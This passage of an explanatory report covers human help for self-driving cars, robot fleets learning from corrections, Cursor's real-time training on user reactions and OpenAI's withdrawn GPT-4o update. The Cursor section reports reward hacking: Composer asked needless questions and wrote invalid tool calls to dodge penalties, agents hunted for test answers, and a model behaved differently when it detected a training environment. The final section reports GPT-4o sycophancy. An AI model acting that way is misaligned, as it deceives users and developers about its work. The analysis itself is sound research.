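| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, companies' figures are not comparable, and the data are confidential |
| Motional | No rate, but a breakdown of one type of request |
| Nuro | Details could expose security weaknesses or proprietary information |
| Tesla | Some of the answers would reveal trade secrets |
| Waymo | The rate per mile has fallen, but the figures are trade secrets |
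| Zoox | No rate; cars request help only when they need additional input |

Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to how well its software performs. This is partly right, because a cautious car that asks for confirmation may be safer than one that never asks, and a company could reduce the number by making its cars guess more often.

The second number that Markey requested, the share of answers that change the car's plan, is harder to dismiss because it indicates how much the advice is worth, as the rejection rates for plans and permission prompts do for Claude Code. Regulators would also need to know how many of those changes were mistakes. Waymo said that it logs every interaction and audits them regularly, so it should be able to estimate both numbers.

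Markey also found that Waymo was the only company with advisers abroad. About half of its advisers were in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. Waymo replied that it trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars operate, and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. Tesla was the only company to say that its staff could drive a car remotely in service, though only as a last resort and at up to 10 mph.

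The senator's office also found that average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, which it considers a serious risk. It cites research that found a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A car that has already stopped can probably tolerate such a delay. The power cut suggests that time spent in the queue can matter far more, but Waymo gave Markey only the average response time, not the worst. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its capacity.

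### Whether cars are learning to ask less

Waymo told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expected the improvement to continue, but it gave no figures or dates. It also mentioned an independent audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification firm, but described it as covering the training and safety of remote assistance, not the frequency of requests.

The claim is plausible, but fewer requests per mile does not necessarily mean less work for advisers. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. By February they were driving more than four million. Requests per mile would have had to halve in about four months to keep the total number of requests constant.

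Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid objects, the share fell to about 6%. This suggests that the cars learned to handle a common problem, although the share could also have fallen because other types of request increased.

Fewer routine questions could leave a centre less prepared for a surge. Waymo says it will adjust staffing to the rate of requests. Suppose the cars in the earlier example learn to ask half as often on an ordinary day, and the company reduces its advisers from 70 to 35. If the power cut still makes 1,000 cars ask every ten minutes, the fleet needs about 117 advisers, more than three times the number on duty.

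The companies disclosed little about what they do with the answers. Motional said that routes reviewed by its staff can become training data, which would reduce the need for help across its whole fleet. Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product. May Mobility uses its records to find sessions that advisers could have handled better, and turns those into simulations for training staff. Waymo likewise trains advisers on recordings of real events, but did not say in its letter whether it also uses their answers to train the driving software.

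If a company uses the answers as training labels, it has to check them first. If Waymo had used the "No" from Austin, it would have trained its software to treat a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms as having no active signals. Later evidence can reveal some of these errors. For example, the bus in Austin carried cameras that recorded what had happened.

### Rules proposed since

In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. He also promised a bill that would set standards for advisers' location and qualifications, communication delays, and reporting. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, had already argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed a need for such regulation.

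Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a separate federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, in July. Supporters say it would set national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The bill followed the power cut and further traffic jams on 4 July. DiFeliciantonio writes in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026) that these events prompted public scrutiny of the cars.

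A bill in Washington, DC, deals with staffing more directly. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that the 9 November version would let the city's regulator set a ratio of remote staff to vehicles, limit working hours and require a driving licence. The bill would also limit each company to 200 vehicles.

A ratio of advisers to cars is easy to check but hard to choose. Waymo had one adviser for every 43 cars in February. In the example above, that is ample for an ordinary day, but the power cut would require one for every 23. If the advisers also serve other cities, they may be busy when this city needs them, even if the local ratio is high enough. A regulator could instead limit how long a stopped car may wait for an answer, and require companies to show in a simulated power cut that they can meet the limit.

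## Robot fleets that share human corrections

Waymo did not tell Senator Markey whether it trains its driving software on its advisers' answers, but robotics researchers have published detailed experiments in which robots that handle objects learn from human corrections. When a robot is making a mistake, a person takes control, and the developer uses the recording to retrain the policy that the whole fleet runs.

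### Why imitation drifts

Developers often teach a robot by imitation. They record people doing a task and train a policy to choose the action the person chose in each situation. Skilled people rarely get into difficulty, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovery. A policy that learned to drive from someone who always kept to the middle of the lane has no example to follow once a small steering error takes it towards the edge, so it is more likely to make another error and drift further.

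Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly these errors add up. Let ε be the policy's chance of a mistake at each step in the situations that the expert meets, and T the number of steps in the task. The expected number of mistakes can then be as high as

T² × ε

T appears twice because the policy can go wrong at any of the T steps, and one mistake can lead to mistakes at all the remaining steps. If ε is 0.1% and the policy never recovers from its first mistake, it will average about 5 mistakes in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. A policy with a 0.1% error rate in every situation, including after a mistake, would average only 0.1 mistakes in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

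Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a first policy.
2. The policy attempts the task, and the system records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the right action.
4. The developer adds the labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.

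The car's drift towards the edge now becomes a training example labelled "steer back". Christiano's argument for on-policy data was similar, but it was about ratings instead of actions.

With enough rounds and data, the policy's extra loss compared with the expert is at most about

u × T × ε

where ε is now the error rate on situations that the learner itself reached. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. An expert who can get back on course within a few steps keeps u small, so the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If nobody can undo the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the limit again grows with the square. DAgger therefore offers no better guarantee against the irreparable errors that the catastrophe theorems address.

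### A budget for interventions

Labelling every situation with the right action is laborious, and people find it hard to judge that action when they are not controlling the robot. Many robot developers instead let a person take over and record that person's actions. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to step in, and so has to watch the robot all the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot decide when to ask for help, within a limit on interventions that the developer sets.

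At each step, the robot calculates novelty and risk, and it asks a person for help when either is above its threshold. Novelty is how much several policies, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about what to do. Risk is one minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task. If the budget for human help is 1% of steps, the system sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of previously visited situations exceeded. The robot takes back control when its own choice is close to the person's and the risk is below the median.

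In one test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Its budget was to ask for help in 1% of steps, but it asked in 1.15% because of novelty and in another 0.79% because of risk. The total was nearly twice the budget because the novelty and risk thresholds were each set to allow 1%.

| Method | Interventions per run in training | Human actions per run | Success without help afterwards |
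|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

The figures for interventions and actions cover successful runs only. ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least often but kept them longest. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as the number of interventions times the sum of the switching delay and the number of actions per intervention. By that formula, ThriftyDAgger was less of a burden than SafeDAgger if a switch took at least as long as about eight actions, but less of a burden than LazyDAgger only if a switch took at least as long as about 52.

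The researchers also had ten people each supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods. The players also found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, too small a difference to show which is better.

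A budget makes it easier to plan people's time, and the researchers suggest lowering it at night, when fewer people are available. But it doesn't take into account whether a question is worth a person's time. A robot that has mastered its task will still ask about the riskiest 1% or so of situations, even if it could handle them all.

### Sharing a few people among many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the problem to a fleet and called it interactive fleet learning. N robots run the same policy on separate copies of a task, and a much smaller number of people, M, can help. At each step, a rule assigns people to robots, with at most one person per robot and one robot per person. The person either steers the robot or, if it is stuck, resets it. The developer adds every recording of a person steering to a single dataset and retrains the shared policy on it.

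An intervention therefore rescues one robot now and teaches all N of them. The scheduling models for software agents counted only the first benefit. To measure both, the researchers proposed the return on human effort:

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The first factor converts the totals into reward per robot and time per person, and the 1 prevents division by zero. Suppose 100 robots with 10 helpers complete 600 tasks, each worth 1, and use 200 units of human time. The return is 0.30. If the robots have learned enough to complete the next 600 tasks with only 50 more units, the return rises to 0.48.

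The measure is flawed because a fleet that completed only 10 tasks without any help would score 1.0. As a ratio, it also cannot show whether another hour of help is worth its cost, which subtracting the cost from the value of information would show.

The best rule tested, called C.U.R., sends people first to robots that are stuck, then to uncertain ones, then to those likely to get stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots where they are, because resetting them does not train the policy. People spend that time steering other robots, which improves the whole fleet.

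The main experiment had 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, which were trained programs rather than people. C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives. The researchers then ran each trained policy with no more steering, only resets, and counted completed tasks:

| Task | Random allocation | Most uncertain robot first | C.U.R. | The supervisor itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
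| Two-legged walking | 746 | 618 | 771 | 894 |
| Four-legged walking | 207 | 257 | 257 | 293 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 7,360 | 3,032 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

Allocating help at random produced the best policy for the hardest task. Asking at random had also done well in several of the environments that Danesh and colleagues tested. Adding supervisors stopped helping after a point. On the walking tasks, 50 supervisors achieved little more than 25, and 10 gave the highest return on effort.

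In a test on real hardware, two people helped four robot arms push a cube to a target. C.U.R. again performed best, but only by a small margin over three runs. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a worse guide to when a robot needs help if the supervisors are real people. When two pushes are equally good, people will sometimes choose different ones, and a policy trained on both looks uncertain even when it needs no help. These are early results. The simulated supervisors were identical and could switch robots instantly, and the people in the hardware test were the researchers.

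### Adding the robots' own experience

Researchers have since applied these ideas to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe one such model from the company Physical Intelligence. They argue that corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the task, even experts' corrections vary in quality, and those corrections cannot improve subtle aspects of performance such as overall speed.

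They therefore pooled demonstrations, corrections, and the robots' own successful and failed attempts. A second model learned to predict how many steps remained before success. The system tagged every human correction as positive. It tagged any other action as positive if it advanced the task enough compared with the second model's prediction, and as negative otherwise. They trained the policy on all the tagged data, then ran it with the tag set to positive so that it would produce better actions.

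The final version more than doubled the number of espressos made and varied laundry items folded per hour, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task. It also roughly halved failures on both tasks. For assembling boxes, each of two training rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 attempts with corrections. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts on four robots and no corrections. Output still rose by 50% over two rounds, so corrections do not account for all of the gain on boxes.

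Tagging every correction as positive assumes that the expert is right in every detail. *BEE* (2026) instead predicts how much people's corrections vary in each dimension of movement, and keeps the policy close to the human only in the dimensions where corrections are consistent. For example, people guiding a plug into a socket might agree closely on its height but approach from different sides, so the policy would stay close to them on height but not on the side of approach.

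The fleets have also grown. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on attempts and corrections from 16 two-armed robots. The policy reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea.

### Whether corrections help another robot

In the most direct test, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) pooled corrections from different numbers of robots and tried the resulting policies on two robots that had contributed nothing, with 60 attempts on each. The table shows the success rates.

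| Task | Demonstrations only | Corrections from 1 robot | From 4 | From 8 | From 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 36% | 86% | 91% | 98% | – |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65% | 77% | 81% | 86% | – |
| Charging a phone | 16% | 1% | 59% | 59% | – |
| Assembling a stool | 63% | 2% | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Packing a phone | 2% | 2% | 33% | 65% | 68% |

Corrections can transfer between robots of the same model. On two of the tasks, though, corrections from a single robot almost destroyed what the policy had learned from demonstrations. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also supplied more corrections. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of more varied corrections from the benefit of having more of them.

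Beyond eight robots, more corrections helped little or made results worse, possibly because the operators could not monitor so many robots properly. The operators were also fallible advisers. When they controlled the robots themselves, they packed the phone correctly in 75% of attempts, and individual success rates ranged from 25% to 95%.

The researchers then stopped collecting corrections. The robots kept working, and people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. After a failed attempt, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and found the ten most similar stretches in successful attempts, often by other robots. It then trained the policy on those stretches more often. With 96 robots, success at packing rose from 79% to 98%. With 16 robots, it reached 87%, or 64% when the system sampled evenly from successful attempts instead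 of looking for similar stretches.

This method also needed a large fleet. With only four robots, success at packing fell from 79% to 51%, perhaps because they produced too few varied successes to learn from. People still had to judge the outcome of every attempt and put the objects back, and the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day.

Robots of the same model can differ enough to change how well a policy works. After learning from human corrections from eight robots, the phone-charging policy succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts on one test robot and 28 of 60 on the other.

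The evidence for transfer between tasks is weaker. Yu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task. The 95% average in *Learning while Deploying* shows that one policy can learn eight tasks together, but it doesn't show that corrections to the policy's tea-making improved its restocking. To test that, researchers would have to leave out one task's corrections and see whether performance on the others fell.

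### When sites keep their recordings

Pooling recordings involves a lot of data. A recording of one attempt at packing a phone took up about 1.6 gigabytes, so the day with 96 robots produced roughly 15 terabytes. A household or hospital may also refuse to upload video from its rooms. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes an alternative developed at Google for phones. In this method, called federated averaging, each device trains its own copy of the model, and a server combines the copies without receiving the data.

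As an invented example, suppose a robot has to learn one number, w, the grip force in newtons it should use per kilogram of box. Site A handles 1 kg boxes, and its 100 corrections show that the right force is 12 newtons. Site B handles 3 kg boxes, and its 100 corrections show that the right force is 30 newtons.

1. The server sends the current w to both sites.
2. Each site trains on its own corrections. Site A arrives at 12 and site B at 10.
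3. The sites send back only those numbers, and the server averages them. Because both sites have 100 corrections, they count equally, and the result is 11.
4. The server sends out 11, and the process repeats.

If both sites had needed the same w, averaging would have found it just as well as pooling the recordings. Since they differ, it does worse:

| Method | w | Error at site A | Error at site B | Sum of squared errors |
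|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled recordings | 10.2 | 1.8 too weak | 0.6 too strong | 3.6 |
| Averaged models | 11 | 1 too weak | 3 too strong | 10 |

An error in w matters more for a heavy box. Training on the pooled recordings accounts for this, but taking a plain average of the two models does not. Repeating the training and averaging doesn't help, because each site's training moves the model back to that site's own answer. The server could reach 10.2 by averaging after every small training step, but the sites would then have to communicate far more often. McMahan and colleagues' method needed 10 to 100 times fewer exchanges than one that synchronised after every step. They also found that it worked well when devices had different data, although none of their four datasets came from robots.

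Neither value of w suits both sites. A rule of 3 newtons plus 9 newtons per kilogram would fit both exactly, and a model that could learn both numbers would learn this rule from pooled recordings or from enough rounds of averaging. Differences between sites therefore do less harm when the model can detect what distinguishes them. If site B's boxes needed a firmer grip because of a slippery coating that the robot could not detect, no shared rule would work, and each site would need its own adjustment.

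Yu and colleagues tested on held-out robots but not on held-out sites, so their results do not show how well corrections from one warehouse or home would work in another. A developer could test this by training with and without site B's corrections and comparing the results at site A. If B's corrections made the results at A worse, a developer using federated averaging would struggle to find out why, because the recordings stay at site B.

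## Cursor: a coding model trained on its users' reactions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, gets much of its supervision from people trying to write software, whereas the robot fleets relied on dedicated supervisors. It records whether users keep what the models produce, and has used those reactions to retrain the models several times a day. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product has been called Grok Build since 30 November.

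Cursor has trained two models this way. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. Composer is an agent that takes a request in ordinary language, then reads and edits files and runs commands.

### From reaction to new model

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the loop for Composer:

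1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, to its users.
2. The editor records how they respond, for instance whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied message.
3. Cursor's software turns these interactions, which amount to billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), into rewards.
4. Training adjusts the model so that actions with higher rewards become more likely.
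5. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, a private collection of programming tasks drawn mostly from the company's own work.
6. If no result has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the loop starts again.

One round takes about five hours, longer than a round for Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, and that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. About 25 to 33 million requests therefore arrive between updates, although Tab shows a suggestion for only some of them.

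The usual alternative is to train a coding agent in simulated sessions. Cursor does this too, but a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. Federico Cassano of Cursor said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect when its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in real use.

### A reward that sets a threshold for speaking up

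A suggestion from Tab is a kind of question, and the programmer answers it by pressing a key to accept or by continuing to type. Too many bad suggestions break the programmer's concentration. Tab should show nothing when even a perfect model could not predict what the programmer will type next.

GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter to decide when to show a suggestion. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that the filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. The Tab team's best guess is that the score estimated how likely the user was to accept the suggestion. They wanted Tab itself to learn when to suggest nothing, so they built the threshold into the reward.

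In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero, the reward for silence, exactly when p is greater than 25%. The same construction works for any threshold t. If an accepted suggestion earns 1 − t and a rejected one −t, the expected reward is

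(1 − t)p − t(1 − p) = p − t

To choose t, a developer has to decide how many rejected suggestions one accepted suggestion is worth.

| Threshold | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Rejections that cancel out one acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.85 | −0.15 | 5.7 |
| 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.11 |

Horvitz's LookOut needed an explicit probability to compare with its thresholds, but Tab only has to learn whether each situation falls above or below the threshold. Because it never has to output a probability, nobody has to correct an overconfident one. The actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

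When Tab stays silent, Cursor doesn't learn whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. The training method relies on some randomness in the model's choices to keep testing both silence and suggestions. If Tab became almost certain to stay silent in some kind of file, Cursor would get hardly any evidence that Tab should make suggestions there.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The benefit came from removing bad suggestions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

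### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab and Composer learn by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that nudges a model towards the choices that earned high rewards. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the model chooses action a in situation s, and R for the reward. The direction in which to adjust the model is the average of

R × gradient of log π(a | s)

over actions that the model itself chose. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so a rare choice gets a larger push each time it occurs. That makes up for its rarity, but only if the data came from the model that is now being trained.

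In an invented example, Tab can show either of two suggestions, A or B. Users accept A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, so under the simplified reward A earns 0.15 on average and B earns 0.35. An old version of the model showed A 90% of the time. Training has since moved the model to an even split, so each unit of reward now pushes the model by the same amount whichever suggestion it showed.

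| Data | Total reward for A in 100 cases | Total reward for B in 100 cases | Suggestion that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the old model | 90 × 0.15 = 13.5 | 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 | A |
| From the current model | 50 × 0.15 = 7.5 | 50 × 0.35 = 17.5 | B |

Training on the old data pushes the model towards the worse suggestion. A developer can correct for this by reweighting the data, much as Christiano divided by the chance of review, but rare choices then get very large weights, which makes the results noisy. Cursor instead replaces the model quickly and collects new reactions. Jackson and colleagues add that old data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

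### What the company measured

Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users and comparing the outcomes. The tests ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. According to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* (2026), the results were announced on 26 March 2026.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the code | +2.28% |
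| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

Changes this small are hard to detect without pooling data from many users. If users had kept 80% of edits before, a 2.28% improvement would raise that to about 82%, and a test would need roughly 8,000 edits from each version to detect the difference reliably. One programmer who received 50 edits a day would take most of a year to supply those 16,000 edits.

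The company measured its own product and did not publish the number of users, the underlying rates or the margins of error. The measures are also close to what the training rewards, so an increase in edits that people keep is good evidence that the training worked as Cursor intended, but weaker evidence that the programmers ended up with better software.

### Questions as a way to avoid a penalty

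Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but with this reward, Jackson and colleagues write, "the incentive never reverses", and the share of responses with an edit falls steeply if nobody intervenes. Staff noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

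Cursor has not published the reward, but a simple invented one has the same flaw. Suppose an edit gets a reward of 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user discards it, while a question gets 0. If the user keeps an edit with probability p, its expected reward is 2p − 1. A question therefore has a higher expected reward than any edit with less than a 50% chance of being kept, even if the answer would not help at all.

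The incentive is even stronger if the model also gets credit for the edit it makes after the user replies. The table compares three tasks.

| Task | Chance that the user keeps the edit, without and with an answer | Expected reward for editing at once | Best reward after a free question | Best reward after a question that costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90%, 92% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous | 40%, 90% | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
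| Too hard for the model | 30%, 30% | −0.40 | 0 | −0.50 |

If asking a question carries no penalty, the model should ask about all three tasks. It bothers the user about the clear one for a gain of 0.04. It never edits on the hard one, because another question is always better than an attempt.

With a penalty of 0.5 per question, the model makes the edit for the clear task immediately, attempts the hard task, and asks only about the ambiguous one. The penalty builds into training the usual comparison between the value of an answer and the burden of asking. At 0.2, which may be closer to the real burden on the user, the model still asks a question to avoid the hard task. Above 1, it guesses on the ambiguous task instead of asking.

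Here the penalty for asking a question has to both account for the user's attention and discourage evasion. A developer could separate these purposes by setting the penalty for a question at 0.2 and scoring a session that ends without a usable edit as a failure, at −1. The model would then ask about the ambiguous task and attempt the other two. The risk is that this scoring also penalises an agent that rightly concludes it should leave the code alone.

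Tab also earns 0 for doing nothing. This does no harm in Tab's case because programmers haven't asked it for anything and just keep typing when no suggestion appears, whereas someone who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets a question back still needs the bug fixed.

The episode also shows that training can make a model respond strongly to the penalty for asking a question, in this case a penalty of zero that nobody had meant to set. Most of the models that Pathak and Krishna tested hardly reacted to a penalty stated in the prompt.

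### Broken commands

Composer must write a tool call in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call, so Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by writing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The developer threw away the examples with broken calls, but the model probably learned to make such calls from the remaining examples. On a hard task, most valid calls led to a penalty, so training made them less likely. The probabilities of all the possible actions add up to 1, so the broken calls became more likely.

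In both failures, the model's own action decided whether it would be scored. Christiano's coin rules this out, because the agent cannot influence it.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Both cases are examples of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases this risk, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data and converts it into rewards. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Each attempt "becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve the training.

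The argument works well for cheats that depend on an artificial task. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a talk by Lee Robinson of Cursor, describes agents that searched a project's history for the solution, or looked online for copies of public tests that revealed the answers. A real user's problem usually has no hidden answer, and if it does, finding it is helpful.

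The argument is weaker for the two failures in live training. Users who received needless questions may well have been annoyed, but the reward did not reflect it, or the model would not have kept asking. Cursor found the problem because staff were watching the editing rate. Real users expose cheating only if the developer measures the right reaction or looks at something besides the reward. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", a condition that was not met here.

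### Acceptance is not correctness

Even an honest reaction shows only whether the output looked right to the user at the time. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A mistake in how a program handles leap years could easily go unnoticed for that long.

This can mislead training. For example, suppose users keep 95% of correct edits. The first version of a model is correct 80% of the time, and users keep 60% of its wrong edits. The second version is correct only 78% of the time, but its mistakes look more convincing, so users keep 75% of them.

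First version: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 88.0% kept

Second version: 0.78 × 0.95 + 0.22 × 0.75 = 90.6% kept

The worse model scores 3% higher, a bigger gain than Cursor reported for Composer 1.5. Conversation ratings have the same weakness, since people may prefer an answer that flatters them. The tests Cursor runs before each release would probably catch a large drop in correctness, but a drop of two points could look like random variation.

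A commenter on Hacker News suggested measuring whether the code survived review by colleagues, whether it was still running two months later, and how many incidents it caused. These measures would be much closer to correctness. But with a new checkpoint every five hours, the model would have changed nearly 300 times in two months, so the data would no longer be on-policy. Even if these outcomes arrive too late to serve as rewards, Cursor could use them to check whether its quick measures predict lasting quality.

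Some of this delay will come anyway as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours between replies. Reactions will then be rarer but more informative, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### What Cursor did next

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large training run in simulated sessions that rewarded good coding style and communication and penalised bad habits, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Staff watched for new habits and added rewards in response. They also tested how the model handled ambiguous requests, and whether it refrained from editing code when the user had only asked a question. Together, these two tests cover both ways a penalty for asking questions can go wrong.

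The run also put a price on the user's waiting time. The penalty for an amount of work x, which combines the length of the model's output with its tool calls and turns, is

((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the first three units of work cost 2, but three more units after the first 99 cost only 0.3. The reasoning is that users notice extra effort much more on a quick job than on one that takes hundreds of steps. A charge for questions could follow a similar curve.

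A single reward for a long session barely shows which step was wrong, a problem Cursor addressed when training Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, the developers inserted a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and saw how the model's probabilities changed. They then trained the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint, for that step only.

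By the time of Robinson's talk, Cursor was also using its users' reactions less directly. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comments and A/B tests to find weaknesses, then wrote tests and training tasks that targeted them. One group of tests covered when the agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust a user who has already confirmed a decision. Robinson noted that people's preferences differ, which a single shared reward cannot reflect.

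More recent models are trained on the records. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, on a mixture that included trillions of tokens of interactions between users, code and tools. Neither the Composer 2.5 announcement nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* mentions real-time RL, so it is unclear whether Cursor still updates any agent every five hours.

Few other developers of coding agents appear to work that quickly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that developers still mostly extract feedback from old logs for the next round of training, although researchers have begun to explore continuous learning.

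Organisations also write code differently, and Cursor has explored adapting Composer to particular ones. That would make the reactions more relevant but leave fewer of them to learn from. A firm with 100 programmers, each receiving 50 edits a day, would need about three days to collect the 16,000 edits in the earlier example, so it could not check for an improvement of that size every five hours.

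Many firms also object to training on their code. *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, published by The Information in October 2026, reported an internal inquiry at Cursor. If a firm withdraws its data after such a report, the shared model loses the reactions of that firm's programmers and learns only from the firms that remain.

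## ChatGPT: what goes wrong when many users' ratings are combined

Cursor's models learned from what programmers did with their output. ChatGPT users can also rate an answer directly with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, trained partly on these ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was too eager to please.

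### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. This tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement is called sycophancy. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

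OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, based on things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also added newer data and changed how ChatGPT uses memory, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations.

OpenAI established that the new model was more sycophantic, but it only suspected that the new reward had contributed. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. It believed that these changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company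 had said more simply that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account mentions retraining the model without the ratings, which would have directly tested whether they contributed.

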